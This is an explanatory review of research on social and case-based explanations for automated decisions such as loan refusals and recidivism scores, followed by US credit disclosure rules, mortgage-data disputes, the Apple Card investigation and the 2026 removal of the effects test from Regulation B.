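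*SoulSeek* (2026) describes a language-model search tool that uses social cues to find relevant posts. Participants trusted posts more when they came from people in similar circumstances, and one said they would trust job information more if it came from another computer science student. This is evidence that such posts are persuasive, but as with film ratings, that doesn't mean they help people choose well.

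*Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) proposes adding a fifth question to the original four: which roles and personalities are justifiably attributed to the model, and which does the user attribute to it? In the paper's example, a person with depression treats a chatbot as a psychiatrist, although its designers meant it only to provide therapeutic support. The person may expect medical expertise and genuine concern that the chatbot doesn't have.

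Ferrario and colleagues suggest two remedies but leave the development of both to future work. Companies could publish lists of appropriate and inappropriate roles for their chatbots, with examples. Software could also look for signs of a mistaken role during a conversation and warn the user when the risk passes a threshold.

The fifth question addresses a gap, because colleagues' records could make the problem worse. If a screen shows that most users followed a chatbot's medical advice, a new user may conclude that the chatbot is qualified to give it. But the answer describes the chatbot and its user, so it is a social explanation only if it also refers to other users. The second remedy creates a privacy problem, because to protect people with depression, the software would have to analyse what they say to the chatbot.

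## Experiments that explain a refusal or a risk score by similar people

Researchers have tested how people judge refusals and risk scores when the explanation describes somebody else's case. Unlike a salesperson, who can ignore a recommended price, a refused loan applicant can't overrule the bank. These experiments can measure two easily confused things: how fair people think a decision is (perceived fairness) and how well they can tell unfair decisions from fair ones (detection).

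Perceived fairness is how fair people rate a system's decisions overall, while detection is measured by how much lower they rate faulty decisions than sound ones. Suppose a system decides ten cases, and in three of them the result depends on the person's race. Someone who objects only to those three has detected the faulty decisions, but someone who rates all ten as unfair just has a low opinion of the system. An explanation can raise ratings overall without widening the difference between faulty and sound decisions, much as a chart of neighbours' ratings made readers keen on books without helping them judge which ones they would like.

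### One similar driver

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote short scenarios in which a computer decides against someone. A bank refuses a loan, an employer withholds a promotion, an insurer denies a driver its lowest price, an airline moves a passenger off an overbooked flight, or a bank freezes an account on suspicion of money laundering.

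The researchers tested four styles of explanation. Input influence lists the facts about the person and how much each one counted for or against them. Sensitivity, a form of counterfactual, shows what change in a fact would have altered the result. The two social styles are demographic explanations, which give figures for people of the same age group, gender, income level or occupation, and case-based explanations, which describe the most similar person in the data.

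In the insurance story, Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years and does a fifth of her driving at night. She doesn't qualify for the lowest price. The case-based explanation mentions thousands of similar cases and describes one previous customer, Claire. Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years, made a quarter of her trips at night and had one accident in the following year.

Sarah learns that Claire later had an accident, but not whether the insurer charged Claire the cheapest price, so she can't check whether the insurer treats similar drivers alike, as individual fairness requires. One accident is also weak evidence about Sarah's risk. If 5 of 100 similar drivers had an accident, an insurer free to choose its example could always present one of those five.

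The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a small British city, who each thought aloud while judging 15 stories. Several objected to comparisons with other people. One pointed out that an employee called Joel may have performed badly for reasons that didn't apply to Jing, who was now seeking promotion. Another thought a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, not at the characteristics of others who had failed to repay. A participant who read that 1.5 percent of women had had their accounts frozen complained that nobody could do anything with that information. One participant responded better to counterfactuals and liked the advice that another £2,000 of income would have secured the loan.

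The objection about Joel applies to any prediction made from past data. A list of input influences for the same decision would be based on data about the same past employees, but it wouldn't mention them, so readers would have less reason to think of the objection.

### One explanation at a time or four side by side

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed with each decision and understood the process, and whether they thought the factors were appropriate, the process was fair and the person deserved the outcome.

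In one experiment, 325 people each rated 12 stories, all with the same one of four styles of explanation or all with none. Style made little difference, though it had a significant effect on whether people thought the factors were appropriate and a barely significant one on whether they thought the process was fair in the loan stories. The reported tests appear to compare only the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any style did better than no explanation.

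In the other experiment, 65 people read about an applicant whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. This time, the style affected how people rated the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether they thought the applicant deserved the result. Case-based explanations scored consistently lower than counterfactual ones and occasionally lower than the other styles.

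Binns and colleagues suggest that people get used to a format they see repeatedly and pay more attention to the details of each story. People may also have firm views about which facts a lender should use, and all four styles present the same facts. The design of the experiments probably matters too, because twelve stories that differ in the person, the setting and the size of the loss give participants plenty to react to besides the explanation. When four lenders refuse the same applicant, only the explanation changes. A description of one similar borrower may seem adequate on its own but inadequate next to a statement of exactly how much more income would have been enough.

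Most refused applicants receive one explanation at a time, so the larger experiment is closer to ordinary life. But someone who applies to several lenders could receive several explanations and compare them. A lender that described a similar borrower would then probably make a worse impression than one that gave a counterfactual.

Both experiments measured only perceived fairness. The researchers invented the decisions as well as the explanations, so there was no model whose fairness or unfairness participants could have detected.

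### Past defendants with the same record

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, repeated the comparison of the four styles using a real model and real records. They used the Compas data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to train a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The model gave each input a weight, added up the weights and converted the total into a probability. Its inputs were age group, seriousness of the charge, number of previous convictions, whether the person had juvenile convictions, and race. Its predictions were correct about 67 percent of the time.

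The researchers recruited 160 online workers in the United States. Each worker judged six defendants and saw only one style of explanation. They first made their own prediction, then saw the software's prediction with its explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made the prediction.

For the case-based explanation, a program looked for past defendants with exactly the same inputs and reported what percentage of them had the outcome the software predicted. If there were none, it described the nearest past defendant and whether that person had reoffended. Exact matches were common because the inputs allowed only 200 combinations: five age groups, two kinds of charge, five bands of previous convictions, and two options each for juvenile convictions and race. The 4,222 training records averaged about 21 people per combination. The people described as identical were matched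 on only five fairly coarse facts, and one participant asked whether anyone is really identical if you consider more things.

Half of the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the raw data, and the other half from a model trained on data processed to reduce racial bias. In the first model, the weight for being African American was 0.177, which raises the estimated odds of reoffending by about 19 percent. A white defendant with a 48 percent risk would have a risk of about 52 percent if he were Black, which would move him from the "unlikely to reoffend" group to the "likely" one. Processing the data reduced the weight to −0.036.

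Race could change a prediction only for defendants very close to the 50 percent line. The researchers found 23 such people in the test data. Every participant judged two of these cases and four in which race made no difference.

On average, participants rightly gave lower fairness ratings to the raw model's predictions than to the processed model's, and to predictions where race had changed the result. However, the 33 percent who considered race a fair or neutral factor didn't rate the raw model's predictions lower.

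Case-based explanations received the lowest fairness ratings, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Each style was rated by only about 40 people, and the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's existing views about race and machine learning. Even then, if style had no effect on ratings, gaps this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 for the comparison with the input-influence style and 8 times in 100 for the demographic style. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair, and Binns and colleagues' side-by-side experiment makes that more believable.

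The gap in fairness ratings between race-affected cases and the others was wider with counterfactuals than with lists of input influences. It also seemed wider with case-based explanations than with those lists, though that difference narrowly missed significance. Explanations that focused on the individual case therefore did more to separate suspect predictions from ordinary ones. Case-based explanations seem to have done this even though they scored worst for fairness overall.

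But the counterfactuals and the case-based explanations probably widened the gap for different reasons. Only the counterfactual stated that the software would have made the opposite prediction about a defendant called Nolan if he had been white. The software was also least confident in its predictions about the race-affected defendants, averaging only 52 percent. Participants who read that barely half of the identical defendants had reoffended may have rated the prediction lower because it was little better than a coin toss, without suspecting that race had affected it.

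### A poor explanation or thin grounds for the decision

Users may rate case-based explanations poorly because the explanations tell them little about how the software works and mislead them about its reasons. Or users may dislike learning from the explanations how little evidence there is for a prediction about one person.

There is a good argument that case-based explanations are poor. Dodge and colleagues' model used weights learned from all 4,222 records, which the input-influence explanation displayed in simplified form. The model didn't look up identical defendants, but the case-based explanation led one participant to object that the software had unfairly compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals". Participants also complained that the case-based style gave little information about how the software reached its conclusion.

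The same participant also complained that only a little over half of those 22 people had reoffended, which is harder to dismiss. If the number was 12, the true rate for such defendants could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 73 percent. A model trained on thousands of records can narrow that range by also learning from people whose records differ slightly. But if the true rate is close to 50 percent, no amount of data will show whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Showing so few matches therefore makes the model's estimate look less certain than it is, but the nearly even split fairly reflects the uncertainty about the defendant.

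In 24 percent of the test data, between 45 and 55 percent of the identical past defendants had the outcome that the software predicted. In 16 percent, fewer than half did, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was supposed to justify. Dodge and colleagues treat this as a limitation of case-based explanations, which they call unsound. They are unsound as descriptions of the model, but a defendant whom the software labels as likely to reoffend has an interest in knowing that most people with the same record did not. That fact would also be useful to a defence lawyer, even though the software did not use it directly.

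One way to separate the two causes is to check whether ratings drop in every case or only when similar people's outcomes weakly support the prediction. If people dislike the format itself, their ratings should be low even when 95 percent of identical defendants reoffended. Dodge and colleagues' results lean towards the second pattern, because ratings for the closest calls seem to have fallen further with case-based explanations than with lists of influences. Participants' comments on the demographic style also fit this pattern. One found the share of people with more than ten convictions who had reoffended "staggering" and thought it justified the prediction, while another thought the percentages weren't high enough and the case could go either way.

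Claire's single accident, which the researchers chose, doesn't show how strong the insurer's evidence is, because a reader can't tell from it whether 5 or 95 of 100 similar drivers had accidents. Dodge and colleagues' explanation was also labelled "case-based", but it mostly showed a proportion. The low ratings in Binns and colleagues' experiment are therefore more likely to reflect a poor explanation, whereas those in Dodge and colleagues' experiment probably reflect, at least in part, weak grounds for the decision.

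### Which comparisons people prefer

Both experiments also used comparators whose cases supported an unfavourable result. Claire had an accident, and the past defendants whose records supported a high-risk label had reoffended. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) included a comparator whose case had gone well. The study surveyed people in the United States in early 2022 and analysed 698 responses. Each person read one of six scenarios and then ranked six explanations of the result. The scenarios were a loan refusal, a delayed arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or a bad medical result, and a welcome or an unwelcome film recommendation.

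| Explanation | Comparison with | Details given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody | All the factors |
| Counterfactual | The same person with different details | Only the deciding ones |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who had the opposite outcome | Only the deciding ones |
| Contrast with the past | The same person when the outcome was different | Only the deciding ones |
| Full case-based | Someone who had the same outcome | All the factors |
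| Brief case-based | Someone who had the same outcome | Only a few |

Participants ranked the explanations by whether they were detailed enough, understandable, useful and trustworthy, and by overall preference. Across all scenarios combined, the complete explanation ranked first and the brief case-based one ranked last on every measure.

The ranking was different for the loan refusal, where the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular explanations and the complete explanation did worse than elsewhere. People who received bad medical news also rated the contrast with a healthier user about as highly as the complete explanation. In its discussion, the paper includes decisions that someone wins or loses among the situations where contrasts work less well, which doesn't fit its own loan results.

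People don't reject every explanation that mentions somebody else. A refused applicant seems to want to hear about someone who got the loan more than about someone who was also turned down. Participants explained that a contrast with someone who had the opposite outcome gave them something to apply to their own lives. In this respect, the contrast serves the same purpose as a counterfactual.

Either kind of comparator can help someone check whether a bank is consistent. But applicants who see only the kind they prefer will always see an approval, along with the differences the bank's designer chose to explain it. They may then believe that those differences justify the refusal, without knowing how many other people who differed in the same ways got the loan.

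Some participants didn't want comparisons with other people. In their written comments, 77 of the 698 participants mentioned comparisons, and Ahn and colleagues sorted most of these comments into groups.

| View | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Dislikes any comparison | 13 |
| Dislikes comparison with other people | 14 |
| Dislikes comparison with similar people | 14 |
| Likes comparison with typical or similar people | 17 |
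| Likes comparison with people who had the opposite outcome | 6 |
| Likes comparison with their own past | 4 |

Those who disliked comparisons wanted the explanation to focus on themselves, and argued that everyone's circumstances differ in ways an AI may not take into account. Binns and colleagues heard the same objection about Joel and Jing. The numbers are too small to show how common each view is, and people who didn't mention comparisons may still have had an opinion, but they show that no single choice of comparator would suit everyone. The 17 people who liked comparison with similar others ranked the two case-based explanations first and second, while all three groups who disliked comparisons ranked them last.

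Participants also liked explanations that mentioned factors they already believed were important. In the loan scenario, they often named employment and income as obvious factors. This preference for plausible explanations can conflict with giving faithful ones if a model relies on something less obvious.

The survey didn't measure perceived fairness or detection, and participants were told that the AI was reliable and accurate, so they had no reason to look for problems. Everyone also saw all six explanations together. Binns and colleagues' results suggest that the differences would have been smaller if each person had seen only one.

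### Similar applicants as a check on the AI

People who make decisions with an AI's help can also use similar cases to judge whether its advice is right. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, participants judged eight requests and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. One of the six groups saw the AI's predictions for three nearest neighbours.

The neighbours had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people followed the AI, or on how difficult they found the task. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy of several percentage points. Some participants found the neighbours a quick and easy way to compare applications, and the same number said the explanations lacked detail or were hard to trust fully.

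The other explanations did not produce a clear improvement either. Counterfactuals came closest, but their effect on accuracy did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set. The AI's stated confidence influenced participants much more. When the AI was confident but wrong, participants followed it 73 percent of the time on one request and 85 percent on another.

The AI was right on five of the eight requests, or 62.5 percent. The people it assisted were right only about 52 percent of the time, based on an average of the published figures for each request. They usually followed its high-confidence mistakes, and they overruled its correct but low-confidence advice about 43 percent of the time.

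Showing the AI's predictions for the neighbours may have been part of the problem. An AI that wrongly rejects one applicant will often wrongly reject similar ones, so its predictions for the neighbours will match the mistake. To find the mistake, a user needs to know the right answers for those neighbours.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants either to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess a person's profession from an online biography. Participants first worked without help, then later judged the same cases with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation showed influential features for half of these cases and the two nearest neighbours for the other half, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each neighbour.

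| | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with AI and influential features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with AI and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who were shown neighbours did better than people without AI and better than the AI alone. Copying the neighbours' true answers can't explain this, because it would have given them 63 percent on income and 60 percent on profession. The improvement over people without AI was statistically significant for profession and narrowly missed significance for income.

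In the published counts, participants reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 decisions where the AI was wrong about both the present case and its two neighbours. They did so in only 9 of the 33 decisions where the AI was wrong about the present case but had been right about both neighbours. The method works when an AI's mistakes occur in clusters of similar cases, but it can backfire when a mistake is isolated, because seeing that the AI was right about the neighbours can reassure people when they should be suspicious.

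The contrast with Cau and Spano's results suggests that neighbours' true answers are more useful than the AI's predictions alone. But Chen and colleagues studied a small, highly educated group, most of whom knew machine learning well. Participants also had to think aloud, which probably made them study the neighbours more carefully. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to the true answers. A real lender would also have true answers only for the people it accepted.

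### Noticing unfair treatment

Finding an error is also different from finding unfairness. A bank that refuses a reliable borrower has made an error, even if it would have refused anyone with the same figures. The experiments by Cau and Spano and by Chen and colleagues had correct answers, so they could measure whether people noticed errors, but neither asked whether the AI treated anyone unfairly. Dodge and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people detect unfairness, because they knew in which cases race had changed the result, but they only asked participants to rate fairness, not to identify those cases.

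Ratings of perceived fairness are a poor measure of unfair treatment because other things also affect them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment with five styles of explanation, including a case-based one. Fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. Binns and colleagues found that people who said they understood a decision process were more likely to think that the person deserved the result (a correlation of 0.36). The researchers hadn't expected a strong link, because they thought that judgments about what someone deserves would depend more on the facts used in the decision than on the process.

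A drop in perceived fairness can mean that an explanation has worked. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, describes a study in which fairness ratings fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was uneven. If the distribution was unjustified, the lower ratings reflected a real problem that the explanations had helped people see.

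In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, lists of input influences got higher fairness ratings than case-based explanations, but were worse at separating the race-affected predictions from the rest. They raised ratings even more among people who already trusted machine learning. A company that chose its explanations by their fairness ratings could therefore end up with the least revealing ones. Binns and colleagues warn about explanations that artificially inflate people's sense of justice, and such a company could use them unintentionally.

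The case-based explanations in that experiment could have shown more if the researchers had chosen different defendants for comparison. The inputs that had to match included race, so the "identical" past defendants were all of the defendant's own race. A Black defendant whom the software placed just over the threshold would learn that about half of the Black defendants with his record had reoffended. He wouldn't see the comparison a lawyer would look for in a discrimination case, which is a white defendant with the same record whom the software placed just under the threshold.

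To make that comparison, the explanation would have to match people on everything except race and show the software's predictions for them, not only whether they later reoffended. None of these experiments tried this. An explanation based on a single real person would also show a stranger that person's criminal record. The counterfactual about Nolan avoided this by changing the race in his own record and rerunning the prediction, which requires access to the model.

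## Credit score comparisons and the Apple Card complaints in the United States

In those experiments, researchers decided what a refused applicant would learn, but in the United States, federal law sets the minimum that lenders must disclose. It doesn't require them to tell applicants how they treated anyone else. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as sex, race and age. Its implementing rules, known as Regulation B, also require lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, writes and interprets those rules.

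### Reasons for a refusal

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and a refused applicant is entitled to the principal reasons. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. But they can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards, as a trade association explains in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

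The law requires the reasons to be the factors that the lender actually used, even if they seem implausible because an applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car.

Other applicants' scores can still affect which reasons appear. The CFPB allows a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Suppose a lender gives points for four factors and approves anyone with a total of at least 100.

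| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 43 | 60 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 105 | 128 |

If the notice gives two reasons, it would list existing debt and length of credit history if the lender compared the applicant with people who just passed, but payment history and existing debt if the lender compared them with all applicants. Someone who received the second notice would probably conclude that they were denied credit because of late payments, although people with almost the same payment record were approved. The notice would not show them those people or the averages.

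### How a credit score compares with other people's

US borrowers receive one official comparison with other people. If a lender uses someone's credit report to set terms that are materially worse than many of its other customers get, it generally has to send that person a "risk-based pricing notice". A lender can avoid sending these notices by giving everyone who requests that kind of credit a disclosure about their credit score. The current rule, in the CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, requires the disclosure to show how the person's score compares with other consumers' scores.

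The lender can show the comparison in a bar graph with at least six bars, each giving the percentage of consumers whose scores fall in a certain range. It can also use another clear graphic or a plain statement. The comparison covers everyone scored with the same model, so it reveals almost nothing about any one person.

Suppose Rosa gets a credit card with an interest rate of 14 percent and learns that her credit score is higher than 40 percent of consumers' scores. Most people have better scores, so she may have reason to check her credit report for mistakes. But she still doesn't know what rate this lender charges other people with her score, or what score would have earned her a lower rate. Two people with the same score may also get different rates because their incomes differ, and the graph doesn't show income.

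Rosa's score may have affected her rate, but her rank among consumers probably didn't. If everyone else's score rose by 50 points, her place on the graph would fall, but a lender that sets rates by fixed score bands would still charge her 14 percent. The official sample notice, *Model form for credit score disclosure exception* (2011), has the heading "Your Credit Score and the Price You Pay for Credit", but the rule doesn't require the notice to include the price that Rosa or anyone else pays.

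A risk-based pricing notice at least implies that other customers of the same lender got better terms. The score disclosure instead ranks the borrower against people who may never have dealt with the lender. In some cases, lenders don't have to send either. In one CFPB example, a card issuer buys two lists of consumers and offers a 10 percent rate to those with high scores and 14 percent to those with low scores. The issuer doesn't have to send a risk-based pricing notice to the people offered 14 percent.

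### Public records of mortgage decisions

Mortgage applicants can find out more about how lenders treated other people. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report every application to the government, which publishes the records without names. These records have long included each applicant's race, ethnicity, gender and income, the amount and purpose of the loan, and the census tract of the property (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2021, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*). A refused applicant could therefore look for people with similar incomes whom the same lender approved for loans on nearby properties.

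Since 2018, all but small lenders have also had to report three major factors in mortgage decisions: the applicant's credit score, debt payments as a share of income, and the loan amount as a share of the home's value. They must also report the recommendation of any automated underwriting system they used. These systems assess applications against the standards of government-related mortgage programmes, and a human underwriter makes the final decision.

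According to *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, a 2021 newsletter from the technology news organisation The Markup, the CFPB publishes the debt and loan-size ratios but removes credit scores and the automated recommendations from the public mortgage data. It cites privacy for removing the scores. It releases some other values only in ranges, and advocates have suggested doing the same with scores. A range such as 700 to 719 would help an applicant find similar people, but it would also make those people easier to recognise, especially in a census tract with few applications.

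A dispute in 2021 centred on the missing scores. Martinez and Kirchner, in *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, analysed more than 2 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare applicants while holding 17 factors constant. They found that lenders were 40 percent more likely to refuse Latino applicants than white applicants. The figure was 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 70 percent for Native American applicants and 80 percent for Black applicants.

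Lenders had argued after an earlier investigation that both ratios and the credit score would explain such gaps. The ratios were now public, and the gaps remained after the reporters included them, so of the lenders' explanations, only the credit score remained untested. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories, and that regulators do not consider the records it used enough to assess fair lending. The Markup replied that the CFPB's own analysis had found higher refusal rates for people of colour even with credit scores held constant.

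Bhutta and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, used the confidential records, including the scores, to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 17 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The automated recommendations, which can't consider race, explained about half of that gap. After the researchers also controlled for credit scores and the two ratios, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

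Both sides were partly right. As The Markup had said, including credit scores didn't remove the gap, but the confidential data suggest that the public records made it look much larger than it was. If lenders refuse 8 percent of white applicants, an 80 percent higher rate for Black applicants would be 14.4 percent, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. With a gap of 2 points, Black applicants would be only 25 percent more likely to be refused. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different loans; Bhutta and colleagues, for example, also included refinancing and government-insured loans.

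Bhutta and colleagues consider the remaining gap an upper limit on discrimination in approvals, because lenders also look at facts missing from the records, such as an applicant's savings. The unexplained gaps between white and minority applicants were largest at lenders that also refused white applicants unusually often for reasons the data couldn't explain. This suggests that strict standards on unrecorded facts cause part of the gap. But such standards may still be unfair if they exclude more minority applicants without a good reason, and Bhutta and colleagues raise this as a possible legal problem. The records also omit people whom lenders discouraged from applying.

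### Couples who compared their Apple Card limits

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. The bank decided who got one and set the credit limits. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur began posting on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law generally treats property acquired during a marriage as belonging to both spouses. He blamed sex discrimination, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

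PaymentsJournal identifies him as Hansson and quotes a reply from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Wozniak wrote that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference to Hansson, and the law didn't require an explanation, because lenders have to give reasons only for refusing credit, not for the limit they set. Without an explanation, each couple compared how the two spouses had been treated. The card's rules made such comparisons more likely. Account holders couldn't authorise anyone else to use their card, so spouses who both wanted one had to apply separately and received separate limits.

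Within days, the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before asking for a higher limit. The increases don't prove that the original limits were wrong, since the bank was also under public pressure. But the comparisons led to a quick review, which the bank's ordinary procedure had not offered.

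The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in New York, investigated whether the bank had broken fair lending law. It looked for two kinds of discrimination: the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex (disparate treatment), and rules that don't mention sex but still produce unequal results (disparate impact).

Investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. In March 2021, the department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of either kind of discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

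The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one spouse had several credit cards and the other had one.

This is much better evidence than two couples' limits, but outsiders can't check it. The report doesn't list the characteristics that the regression held constant or give the size of any remaining difference. The Markup's study had the opposite weakness, because anyone can download its data but the data don't include credit scores. The regression tested the bank's general practice. It probably didn't include Hansson and his wife, whose credit limits had started the complaints, because New York is not a community property state.

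In June 2020, the bank and Apple launched Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to complete to get approved, such as paying down debts or making every payment on time. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The instructions work like a counterfactual explanation combined with a promise of approval. They help applicants who want a card, but they wouldn't have shown Hansson's wife why her limit was so much lower than his, or whether a man with her credit history would have got the same limit.

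### What one comparator can prove

A card issuer may pay more attention to what spouses don't share than to what they do, even though sharing so much makes them seem ideal to compare. Suppose Elena and Marc are married and have joint income and savings. An issuer sets each applicant's limit at $1,000 per point, giving one point for each year of credit history, two for each credit card and five for a mortgage.

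| | Years of credit history | Cards | Mortgage in own name | Points | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc | 12 | 4 | Yes | 25 | $25,000 |
| Elena | 3 | 1 | No | 5 | $5,000 |

Marc's limit is five times Elena's, but the rule ignores both sex and the couple's joint savings. It would give a man with Elena's history the same $5,000 limit. To check whether the issuer treats men and women alike, Elena needs to know the limit of a man with a history like hers.

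If Elena found a man who matched her on all three inputs but had a limit of $10,000, that one pair would show that the issuer had used other information, changed the rule or made a mistake, because an automated rule that always gives the same answer to the same inputs can't produce both limits. The pair wouldn't prove that sex was the reason.

However, a rule that treats people with the same credit history equally may still be unfair. Suppose 100 couples apply. In 70 of them, the husband has Marc's history and the wife has Elena's, and in the other 30 the histories are reversed. The average limit is $19,000 for men and $11,000 for women. This $8,000 gap disappears in a regression that holds credit history constant.

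Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether credit history is a legitimate reason for different limits. Lenders use it because they think it predicts how someone will manage credit in future. But Elena may have spent years paying the household's bills on Marc's cards as an authorised user. The Department of Financial Services warns that relying on this status can leave a spouse with a weaker credit history, even though they may end up liable for the debts. It also acknowledges that lenders can follow the law and still perpetuate inequality, because past discrimination affects the facts that go into credit scores. Comparing more couples wouldn't solve this problem, which is again one of choosing a similarity measure.

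Human underwriting also has the opposite problem, that a real disparity may not show up in any single pair. Two mortgage applicants with the same recorded facts can get different answers because, for example, an underwriter couldn't verify one person's income. Suppose lender A refuses 15 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants with the same recorded facts, while lender B refuses 10 percent of both. The table shows how often one Black and one white applicant, picked at random, would get each combination of results.

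| Result for the pair | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for both | 76.5% | 81% |
| Refusal for both | 1.5% | 1% |
| Refusal for the Black applicant only | 13.5% | 9% |
| Refusal for the white applicant only | 8.5% | 9% |

At lender A, both applicants get the same answer in 78 percent of pairs, and the white applicant does worse in another 8.5 percent. Even a pair in which only the Black applicant is refused is weak evidence, because such pairs are also common at lender B. Someone who thought the lender was equally likely to be A or B should be only 60 percent sure that it is A after seeing such a pair (13.5 / 22.5).

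The disparity is easier to detect with more applicants. With 1,000 applicants from each group, lender A would refuse about 150 Black applicants and 100 white applicants. If the lender treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. With 100 applicants from each group, the expected refusals are 15 and 10, and chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

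More than 5,500 lenders reported mortgage applications in 2019, but only about one percent of them handled enough applications for a statistical analysis of each lender's decisions, according to The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021).

Regulators can also create pairs by sending testers with similar finances to the same lender. This makes the match closer, but the number of pairs is still small. The CFPB tested small business lenders this way in a 2024 pilot. In its 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, it repeated its warning that the findings should not be generalised to the wider market or to specific institutions.

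### Fair lending rules in 2026

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a practice had unequal effects and the lender couldn't justify it. A woman in Elena's position could have used this test to challenge the card issuer's rule, and the issuer might have defended the rule by showing that credit history predicts repayment.

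In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the test. A lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race, intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

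The CFPB mainly argues from the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and the CFPB finds no such wording in the Act. It also worries that the disparate-impact test encourages lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, in order to avoid unequal results.

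Opponents cite a Senate report on the 1976 version of the law, which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Many opponents also consider the disparate-impact test important for finding discrimination by complex AI systems. An automated system can produce unequal results that nobody intended, so a ban limited to intentional discrimination may not cover them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims.

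The change affects credit cards more than mortgages, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that also covers home loans, allows such claims. Under the revised Regulation B, someone complaining about a credit card needs evidence of intentional discrimination. A comparator with the same credit history could help provide that evidence, but the 2026 rule did not change the requirements for refusal notices, so lenders still don't have to identify one.

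Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, and the two sides will submit written arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

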